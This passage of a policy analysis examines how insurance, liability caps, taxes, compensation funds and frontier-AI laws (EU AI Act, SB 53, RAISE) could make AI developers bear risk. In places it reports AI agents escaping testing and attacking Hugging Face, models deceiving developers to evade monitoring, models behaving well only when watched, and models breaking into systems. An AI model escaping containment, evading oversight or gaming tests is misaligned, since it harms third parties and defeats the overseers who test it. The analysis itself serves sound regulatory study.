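*Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) reports that by August, insurers were adding sweeping AI exclusions to cyber, errors-and-omissions and general liability policies at renewal. The law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that a business may have no policy that covers a particular loss, because insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately. Policyholder Pulse notes that it is unclear how firmly insurers will insist on the exclusions or how courts will apply them.

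Catastrophe exclusions are older. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer whose model helped someone shut down a power grid would probably not be covered.

The amounts insured are small too. Semafor reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had at most $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and that accounts of the figure differed. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors was five times that amount, and the company was expected to pay part of it from its own funds. Some AI companies have considered "self-insuring" by setting aside investors' money, according to Econofact. This would provide money for victims but no outside check on the developer.

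A few insurers now sell separate AI policies. The Risk & Insurance article *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes one from Armilla that requires continuing assessments of a model's quality, and one from Testudo for businesses that use generative AI. These insurers face the unusual difficulty that a single fault could lead thousands of customers to claim at once, because those customers may all depend on the same few models.

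### Broad cover or deep cover?

Trout expects little from one form of compulsory insurance, a mandate that would apply to many AI companies, require about $100 million of cover and allow exclusions. Insurers would exclude catastrophes and wait to see what claims came in. The richest developers would buy their policies from captives, which are insurance companies they own.

Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, with at least $2 billion in coverage each for specified catastrophes that the policy could not exclude. The insurer would need a high financial rating and could not be a captive, meaning an insurer owned by the company it insures.

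Even $2 billion of cover can make a precaution worthwhile for a developer when the possible harm is much larger. In the $10 billion example, the precaution would cut the premium on a $2 billion policy from $20 million to $4 million, saving $16 million. It would also reduce the expected loss of the developer's own $2 billion by $16 million. The total saving of $32 million just exceeds the precaution's $30 million cost.

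Nobody sells such policies today. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the limit, but that probably nobody would sell the insurance if the required cover were much above $500 million. Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make existing insurers offer cover jointly if the developers don't.

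A mutual insurer would be financially fragile at first. If five developers each paid an annual premium of 6–10% for $2 billion of cover, it would collect $600 million to $1 billion a year and need two to three years or more to save enough for one full claim. The developers would also own the mutual that was meant to correct their optimism, so they might set premiums too low. Trout's safeguard against this is the financial rating.

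Weil also supports compulsory insurance, with the amount rising as models gain dangerous capabilities, but would let a developer self-insure if its investors supplied enough capital. That is because Weil mainly wants developers to have enough money at stake, whoever supplies it. Trout, by contrast, thinks the largest developers could already pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that private insurers could cover, and that the greater dangers are racing and overconfidence. An outside insurer can help with those, but an insurer owned by the developer can't.

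Any plan that combines insurance with Weil's punitive damages faces a legal obstacle in some American states, which don't allow insurance against punitive damages. Insurers there could not build the cost of near misses into their premiums.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States has required a dangerous industry to insure against catastrophe since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. The Act makes a plant's owner responsible for all the damages that courts award to the public after an accident. If the release of radiation is severe, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. In return, the Act limits what the industry can owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the amounts for an accident at one reactor:

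| Layer | Who pays | Amount available |
|---|---|---|
| First | The plant's insurer | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 covered reactors | Up to $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion |
| Anything above that | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

Reactor owners pay their share of the second layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

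No accident has exhausted the first layer. The largest, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses almost immediately, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The last lawsuit, however, did not end until 2003. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American limit for three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion.

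Critics call the limit an unjustified subsidy that protects the industry from the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters answer that it guarantees victims money they might not get from an ordinary lawsuit.

Capping liability and sharing it across the industry can greatly weaken safety incentives. Suppose the owner of one reactor could halve a 2-in-100,000 yearly chance of a $50 billion accident. This would save society an average of $500,000 a year, but the industry and its insurers would save only $163,000, because they never pay more than $16.3 billion. The owner's average yearly cost from the second layer would fall by about $1,700. The owner has other reasons to be careful, since an accident would destroy its reactor and its insurer can raise its premium. Other owners also have a reason to watch it, because they would pay most of the second layer.

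Nuclear plants operate under strict federal safety rules, so the Act doesn't have to provide all the incentive to be safe. Their good safety record is therefore weak evidence of how the limit affects safety.

### Should AI developers get the same bargain?

Weil thinks the model used for nuclear power is wrong for AI, because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows what rules would make an extremely capable AI system safe. Weil therefore argues that developers should bear the risk of catastrophe themselves or through private insurers, so that they keep looking for ways to make their systems safe. Weil thinks the nuclear model makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims, and adds that the safety rules introduced with it almost stopped the construction of new plants.

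Trout favours liability rules like those for nuclear power, but only for a narrow set of catastrophes that harm third parties. Liability would be strict, so that insurers would gain more from preventing accidents than from legal manoeuvres. Only the developer would be liable. Otherwise the developer, the model's host and the business using it might each have to insure against the same $2 billion accident, and insurers have little spare capacity. Liability would be capped, so insurers would know the most they could lose and premiums would be lower.

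The cap is the hardest part to justify. Trout argues that a high cap would do little harm, because once the possible damages are very large, raising them further probably wouldn't make developers much more careful. No data support this for AI, and Trout's own view of the largest developers' wealth counts against it. If a company could pay $300 billion towards a $1 trillion disaster, a $20 billion cap would reduce its share of the loss from 30% to 2%. The same cap wouldn't change how much a start-up with $5 billion would pay.

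Exclusive liability also has a drawback. A hospital that gave an AI agent unnecessary control over its equipment would owe nothing if the agent caused a disaster, so someone else would have to make the hospital take care.

### Taxing the risk

Trout earlier proposed that the government insure risks above the limits of private insurance and charge developers a premium. Nobody would be left to collect on a policy against human extinction, so that premium would in effect be a tax on the risk. The government could spend the money on safety research.

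A tax avoids several weaknesses of lawsuits because it needs no injured plaintiff, proof of causation or near miss. Its weakness is that officials must be able to measure what they tax. They can do this for carbon dioxide, because a tonne does about the same damage whoever emits it and emissions can be calculated from the fuel a power station burns. With a tax of $100 a tonne, the station saves $100 for every tonne it cuts. Lawsuits over emissions would work badly because nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil argues that AI is the reverse case, because harm will often be traceable to one system and its developer, but nobody can easily measure beforehand how much risk a developer's decision adds.

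Suppose two developers use the same amount of computing power to train similar models. One has taken the $30 million precaution and the other hasn't, so the correct taxes are $20 million and $100 million. If the government can measure only computing power, it might charge each developer the average, $60 million. Taking the precaution then wouldn't lower the careless developer's tax. The tax may still discourage some training, but it discourages careful and careless training equally.

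To do better, a regulator would have to estimate what each model could do, how likely it was to do it with its safeguards in place, and how much harm would follow. It would need new estimates whenever the developer changed the model or its safeguards. Juries would face much the same task under Weil's punitive damages, though they would have a failure to study. Insurers face this task too, but unlike a tax office, an insurer loses its own money if it sets the price too low.

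A regulator could offer a discount for specific safeguards it could check. It would then have to decide which safeguards qualify, which is close to writing a safety standard.

### Paying victims without proving fault

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, during a surge of lawsuits over the diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus vaccine. It is funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. People who believe a covered vaccine injured them must generally apply to the programme before they can sue the manufacturer. An official table lists recognised injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. Applicants whose injury matches the table don't have to prove the vaccine caused it, and no applicant has to prove that anyone was careless. Haykel notes that the programme has paid out more than $4 billion.

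The table saves time because applicants with the injuries it lists don't have to prove causation. Proving it can take years, and applicants with other injuries still have to do so.

Funding compensation for vaccine injuries through a tax weakens deterrence, because a manufacturer pays the same tax however safe its vaccine is. This may matter little for vaccines, because the Food and Drug Administration examines them before they go on sale, and Polinsky and Shavell found no sign that the earlier lawsuits had made them safer. Trout thinks national compensation funds produce the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance and make sense only alongside strict regulation. The United States has no such regulation for general-purpose AI models.

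Haykel, who works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, has explored a similar fund for non-catastrophic harm done by AI agents. It would pay fixed amounts for different kinds of harm. Haykel sees three main obstacles: nobody has enough data to set the companies' contributions, the safest companies would stay out of a voluntary scheme, and those that joined might spend less on safety.

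Haykel suggests that the government collect reports of AI incidents to supply the data, and start with pilot schemes in narrow fields. One pilot could compensate people whose AI financial agents spent more than a minimum amount without permission. This is a sensible start because bank records show the loss and the agent's records may show what the user had authorised. A minimum would keep costs down, but it might exclude small losses such as the reporter's $31.43 on eggs.

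A fund would work much less well for suicides. Families would not have to prove carelessness, but someone would still have to decide whether the chatbot contributed to the death. No table could settle that in advance, because thousands of ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on them. Paying every family would be expensive, and examining each conversation would bring back much of the delay of a lawsuit.

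Haykel also describes two ways to keep some deterrence. In states with no-fault car insurance, people with severe injuries can still sue. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a tax on each barrel of oil, pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. Trout criticises this fund because the tax is the same for every company, but careless companies that are still solvent pay more when the fund recovers money from them.

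The oil model could work particularly well for small losses. If a faulty agent took $500 from each of 10,000 people, hardly any of them would sue. A fund could pay them all within weeks and then bring a single $5 million claim against the developer.

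## What can a regulator do that a court cannot, and where does it fail?

Damages, insurance premiums and taxes change how much a developer pays for creating a risk, but the developer still decides how to respond. A regulator can make part of that decision itself. It can order a test, read the results and, in some legal systems, keep a model off the market before it hurts anyone.

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give officials some of these powers over the most capable models. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

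### The three laws

The EU's rules on general-purpose models are the strongest on paper. Developers have had duties under them since August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect on 27 July, made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

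California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Long passages of the amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, match SB 53 almost word for word.

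| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | SB 53 | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies offering such models in the EU, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" (presumed above 10^25 training operations) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Document the model; if it poses systemic risk, also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, report critical incidents within 15 days | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours, register with the state and help pay for the regulator |
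| Who enforces | The AI Office | The state attorney general | The state attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| In force | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
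| Penalties known by early December 2026 | None | None | None possible yet |

There has been one public dispute over SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

### Setting a standard

A developer facing only the threat of lawsuits has to guess what a future court will call reasonable care, and the most optimistic developer will probably take the fewest precautions. A regulator can set a safety standard that specifies in advance what every developer must do, however safe the developer believes its model to be.

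SB 53 makes only modest use of this power. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer's framework must address ten subjects, including the security of unreleased models and the dangers of using models internally. But the developer decides when a capability counts as dangerous and what to do when a model reaches that point. The state can then penalise the developer for breaking the rules it set for itself.

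This does little to solve the problem of developers who underestimate the danger, because they will write lax frameworks and can then comply with them. It also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. New York's wording is slightly tighter than California's, since it requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's requires them to describe how the developer "approaches" it.

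### Demanding tests and inspecting

A victim's lawyers can use only the evidence that exists, and a developer may not have run the test that would have revealed the danger. A regulator can order the developer to run it. California and New York require somewhat less. Large developers there must publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a model and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though a developer could say they weren't involved at all.

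Inspection helps most with harms that victims can't trace or don't know about. The AI Office can examine a model itself, but neither state law gives officials a comparable right to enter a developer's offices or run their own tests.

California didn't need Hugging Face to sue before it could investigate the attack on the company and go to court itself. The state's lawyers opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state sued on 16 November, only four months after the attack.

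But California says it learned little from its subpoenas. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but did not give details of every incident. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. An inspector with a right of access could have read the records instead of relying on OpenAI to choose which ones to hand over.

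### Requiring incident reports

Courts usually learn nothing through tort cases about failures that injure nobody, and secret settlements hide much of the information about failures that do cause injury. A legal duty to report incidents can cover both kinds of failure if the law defines "incident" broadly enough.

SB 53's definition is narrow. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
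- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm (a risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in one incident)
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

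The attack on Hugging Face caused no known death or injury and far less than $1 billion of damage. Only the last category might have applied, and OpenAI could have disputed every part of it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, now considers the gap a mistake. New York copied California's definition, so its 72-hour deadline wouldn't have applied to the attack either.

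Reports under both laws are exempt from public-records requests. The states will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. This protects security details and trade secrets, but a victim can't use the reports to find out whose model caused the harm.

### Delaying or blocking a model

The threat of damages is weakest for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, and useless for one that would leave no courts to award them. A regulator's power to stop a model doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay.

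Delaying a model's release for testing can also be worthwhile when the danger is unlikely. Suppose a 45-day delay costs the public $1 billion in lost benefits, and the model could cause a $1 trillion disaster. The delay is worthwhile if testing lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. If testing would catch only half of dangerous models, the chance of disaster without testing must be above 0.2%.

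Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. California and New York have no such power. According to MultiState, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model if they themselves determined that it would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The amended law has no such ban.

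The amended law forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers matters such as the company's owners and contact details, not the safety of its models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Authority over releases alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models.

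### Fining a company without waiting for a victim

When harm is hard to trace or is spread thinly across many people, perhaps nobody will sue. A regulator can fine a developer for skipping a precaution whether or not anyone has been hurt, but the fine has to be large enough to deter developers.

Suppose the law requires a $30 million precaution, and a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover is tempted to skip it. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught, unless officials could count dozens of separate violations. The EU's maximum fine for this company would be $600 million, so the precaution would be worthwhile if the chance of paying that fine in full were above 5%.

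California's lawsuit suggests that older laws may be more useful than SB 53 after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. Public-nuisance law lets a judge order a company to remove a danger to the public, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

### What Congress might add

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would go much further than the state laws. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators had published no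 text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

Another bill would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models for 45 days before release, but opponents blocked it. Developers can currently choose to give the government up to 30 days of access.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed the broadest set of powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training as well as releases. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

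Unlike the Senate draft as Stan describes it, Amodei's plan places evaluators inside laboratories and includes powers over training. These measures would cover accidents during testing, like the one at OpenAI.

### Regulators know less than developers

An agency that sets standards for frontier models has to understand them, but most of the people who understand them best work for the companies that build them. The EU AI Office may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

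One reply is to let the companies design their own precautions and have the government check them, which is how *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53. The report argues that a government that acts too early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed, so the first law should produce evidence for later ones. This is a reasonable defence of SB 53 as a first step. But the law's definition of an incident missed the attack on Hugging Face, so it won't produce much evidence, and the report says that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

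Outside testers could do the checking, and they can specialise in ways that a small agency can't. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI risks (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

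Keeping testers independent of developers will be hard. A tester that a developer hires may want to be hired again, and one that depends on the developer for access can lose it. A regulator could reduce both problems by assigning testers and charging developers for the work. New York will already make large developers share the cost of its new office, so a testing fee would be a small extension.

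The pool of experts who can write the rules, enforce them or work for the companies is also small. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, one of its advisers to OpenAI, and another writer to the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports. Such moves carry knowledge into government as well as out of it, and there is no sign that these ones influenced the report.

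### Rules go out of date

The attack that exposed the gap in SB 53's definition of an incident came less than ten months after the bill became law in September 2025. The law's threshold of 10^26 training operations could also go out of date if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. A state department must review such definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's office can add reporting and publication requirements itself, which should be faster.

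Detailed rules can also take effect late. The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses were due to apply in August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed to show compliance weren't ready, as Cooley explains, and the EU postponed most of the rules to December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

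Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law tends to be more adaptable than regulation, because a court decides after the harm how much care was adequate in that case. A regulator can get some of the same flexibility by requiring an outcome and letting the developer choose the method. For example, a rule could forbid agents under test from accessing the internet without permission, but not specify how to contain them. The rule would still make sense after today's containment software was obsolete. If the dates in Representative Casar's letter are right, OpenAI would have broken this rule on 26 May, eight weeks before it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

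This works because officials can observe an escape. They can't observe the chance of a catastrophe, so they can't enforce a duty to prevent catastrophic risk, as in the Senate draft, by checking the outcome. The agency would have to choose things it can measure, such as escapes or the results of particular tests, or judge whether the developer had been reasonable. Judging reasonableness would mean applying something like a negligence standard before an accident instead of after it.

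### Industry influence

Companies can influence a regulator or the legislators who create it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law is somewhat less vulnerable, because a company would have to influence many courts in many states. They add that industry groups have also long taken part in efforts to reform tort law.

California and New York both weakened their AI laws before finalizing them. A California Legislature analysis lists amendments that cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and made developers' assessments of internal risks confidential. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell 2025) reports that the weakening followed lobbying by the technology industry. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by Morrison Foerster, reports that New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, so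 a first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. Legislators may have had other reasons, such as wanting the two states' laws to match, but the remaining fines are trivial for a frontier developer.

Companies may also want strict rules if they hurt their rivals more. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation and to improve their security. It said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems. He thinks such costs could create a "moat" around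 established companies, but that the protections may also be necessary.

Amodei has faced a harsher version of this criticism. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

A company's motive for supporting a rule is weak evidence about whether the rule is good. Whom the rule covers matters more. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold removes most of the worry that the law protects large companies from competition by start-ups, but it also exempts a small company with an unusually dangerous model from those duties.

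### Slow statutes and court challenges

New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, and it will take effect a year and a half later. The chatbot lawsuits have moved at least as fast, but a statute covers every developer once in force.

Companies can also ask a court to stop a new law. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in late 2025 to block a California statute that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Simpson reports in *xAI v. Bonta* that it also sued over Colorado's AI Act in April 2026. LawAI explains that in the California suit, xAI accuses the state of taking its trade secrets and forcing it to speak, and that other developers could use the same arguments against future transparency laws. SB 53 is an obvious target because it mostly requires publication, though it may be easier to defend because it lets developers redact trade secrets. No other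 large developer had joined xAI's challenge, and OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries.

A law that relied on inspections and confidential reports would raise a smaller free-speech problem, because the company wouldn't have to publish anything, but the public would learn less.

### Nobody knows how to make a very capable model safe

Regulators can forbid clearly unsafe practices even if they can't require what nobody knows how to do, which is Weil's main objection to giving them the leading role. According to California's complaint, OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had escaped. If that is true, better isolation and monitoring might have prevented the attack, and regulators could require both before anyone solves the harder problem Weil raises.

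For the harder problem, much depends on whether the developer has to prove that a model is safe or the government has to prove that it is dangerous. Suppose a new model passes every test, but experts' estimates of the chance that it will cause a disaster range from 0.01% to 5%. Neither side can prove its case, so the model stays off the market if the burden is on the developer and is released if the burden is on the government. The power to block releases could therefore amount to a ban or to almost nothing, depending on a burden-of-proof rule that the Senate negotiators had not published.

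A compulsory wait, like the one Amodei proposes, avoids part of this difficulty because officials can impose it without first deciding whether the model is safe. It gives testers time to look for problems and defenders time to prepare for what the model can do. But if the model behaves well whenever it might be under test, testers may find nothing in 90 days.

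## Do lawsuits make companies look for dangers or avoid looking?

The threat of lawsuits gives an AI developer a reason to find dangers before anyone gets hurt, but it can also give it a reason not to look, or to keep quiet about what it finds. This also affects outside testers, because those with 90 days to examine a model will start from what its developer already knows.

### Why not knowing can pay

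Ramakrishnan finds the second effect especially worrying for AI because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. Nobody yet fully understands some of the worst dangers, such as models that escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

A developer that investigates such a danger creates a record. If the model later injures someone, the record may help the victim prove that the model was the cause. It may also prove that the developer knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. A purely self-interested company will therefore investigate too little and publish too little of what it finds.

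Chemical manufacturers also have an incentive not to test their products, but federal officials can order them to. Bad news about a product drives away customers, so companies would have some reason to avoid testing even without lawsuits. A developer that has tested carefully can tell the jury so. Whether testing hurts it in court depends on how much the testing record strengthens the victims' case.

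Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice that will do $50 million of harm. A $1 million study would reveal the problem and lead to a cheap fix that halved the harm. Without the study, the victims have a 20% chance of winning in court, so the developer expects to pay $10 million. With the study, the remaining victims have a 90% chance, because it proves that the developer knew about the problem. The developer then expects to pay $22.5 million in damages, plus $1 million for the study. Society would gain $24 million from the study, but the developer would lose $13.5 million.

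If the fix removed the whole danger, there would be no victims and the developer would gain from looking. The argument is therefore strongest for dangers that a developer can find but can't fully remove, which probably include many of those posed by frontier models. The punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses could further discourage developers from looking, because juries would estimate the risk of catastrophe partly from tests of the model.

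### Four decades of tobacco lawsuits

Lawsuits can also reveal information that a company would never have published. Plaintiffs can demand a defendant's internal documents through a process called discovery, and they have good reason to look for damaging ones. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that private lawyers' investigations helped start car recalls.

Tobacco is the best-documented case, and disclosure took decades. *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999) dates the first lawsuit to 1954. Plaintiffs obtained almost no internal documents until the 1980s, when a few personal-injury cases produced about 1.7 million pages. Minnesota sued in 1994 and obtained about 35 million pages in four years, after more than a dozen appeals over what the companies had to hand over.

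Many of the pages were useless, including thousands about tobacco beetles. But one document was a report by three British scientists who had visited the American industry in 1958. All but one of the people they met believed that smoking caused lung cancer. The report stayed in the industry's files for almost 40 years, while the companies won cases by denying the link.

Even after Minnesota's lawyers had the documents, the judge at first kept them from the public until someone used them as evidence. The judge agreed to open the files only in March 1998 (Los Angeles Times, *Minnesota Ordered to Make Public 33 Million Pages of Tobacco Data*, 1998), 44 years after the first lawsuit.

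The same files support Ramakrishnan's argument. In one, a law firm warned the industry that evidence of addiction would be a plaintiff's most powerful weapon, because a company couldn't say that an addict had freely chosen to smoke. Notes from 1978, apparently of a meeting of tobacco officials, include a complaint that the industry had "abdicated" the direction of its research to lawyers. A research official at Philip Morris wrote instructions to keep documents at a laboratory in Germany and promised to destroy any important ones that colleagues sent to his home. Walburn, who represented Minnesota against the companies, is not neutral, but these are the companies' own papers.

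Guardino and Daynard, in *Tobacco industry lawyers as "disease vectors"*, found that company lawyers had vetted research and told scientists not to publish damaging results. They also say the companies often failed to do safety research at all. Lawsuits don't fully explain this, since a cigarette maker would have wanted to hide the link with cancer even if nobody could sue. The companies' files contain much better evidence of concealment than of research that lawyers prevented, partly because a study that was never done leaves few documents.

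Disclosure also depends on who sues. Minnesota's settlement kept the document collections open to the public, but Garcia's settlement was confidential. The states now suing OpenAI could insist on publication, as Minnesota did.

### Meta's research on teenagers

More recent evidence comes from the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta over harm to teenagers. Judge Yvonne Williams's October 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, from the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, describes four sets of messages between Meta's researchers. The messages date from 2022 and 2023, when Meta already faced many related lawsuits.

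According to two of the messages, Meta's lawyers advised the researchers to remove findings showing that the company knew teenagers were vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. Another message describes efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in court. Meta didn't dispute the accuracy of the messages. But it said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

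Conversations between a company and its lawyers are normally privileged, so the other side can't see them. Williams ordered Meta to hand over the messages under an exception for advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct, though she found only probable cause to believe that this had happened. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in California refused to apply the exception to certain Meta documents about research on young users. In July the District's appeals court left Williams's order in place because it contained no "clear and indisputable" error (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Case Updates*, 2026), which is much weaker support than agreeing with her.

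Although the judges disagreed about privilege, the advice itself is direct evidence that fear of liability affected safety research at a large technology company. But the District won its order two years after it sued, so disclosure need not take as long as it did with tobacco.

### What is known about AI developers

The evidence on AI developers themselves is thin. Nobody has published an internal message in which an AI company cancels a safety test for fear of being sued.

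The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests of GPT-4o into one week, and that Sam Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. But the motive they allege was to launch a day before Google's Gemini, not to avoid creating evidence. They also made these claims before they could use discovery, so their complaint doesn't show what court-ordered disclosure will produce.

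In its answer to the complaint, however, OpenAI says that GPT-4o passed thorough testing, including tests related to users' mental health, and cites the company's published safety scorecard. If that defence succeeds, other developers will have a reason to test and to publish the results, though mainly results that make them look careful.

Anthropic searched for break-ins by its own models and disclosed four, even though the victims might sue. This is evidence that fear of lawsuits doesn't stop all investigation. It is weaker evidence about ordinary testing, because Anthropic was investigating incidents that had already happened and that outsiders might have discovered anyway.

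### Making ignorance more expensive

In their 2024 article, van der Merwe and colleagues suggested three remedies. Legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, make that work count as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. In the medical-advice example, the remedies would have these effects:

| Legal rule | Developer's expected cost without the study | With the study | Does it do the study? |
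|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, and the study gives victims a 90% chance of winning | $10 million | $23.5 million | No |
| Negligence, but the study counts as care, so victims' chance is only 30% | $10 million | $8.5 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, and victims can easily prove causation | $50 million | $26 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, but victims need the study to prove causation (20% chance without it, 90% with it) | $10 million | $23.5 million | No |
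| Negligence, plus a certain $20 million fine for not doing the study | $30 million | $23.5 million | Yes |

Strict liability gives a developer less reason to avoid the study if it would mainly show that the developer knew of the danger, because victims no longer have to prove carelessness. It doesn't help if the study would mainly show that the chatbot caused the injuries. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the 2024 article, now thinks strict liability could make the problem worse. A careful developer can still win a negligence case after the victim has proved causation, but not a strict-liability case, so evidence of causation hurts it more under strict liability. Proof that the developer knew of the danger would also still matter, because it can lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering.

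Counting research as evidence of care works in the example, but it would also reward a developer for tests designed to find nothing, so courts would have to judge how good the tests were.

A legal duty to test is more reliable because it applies even if no victim could win a case. Breaking it would also weaken the developer's defence in a negligence case. But the fine must be large enough, which in the example means more than $13.5 million. That is far more than the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53.

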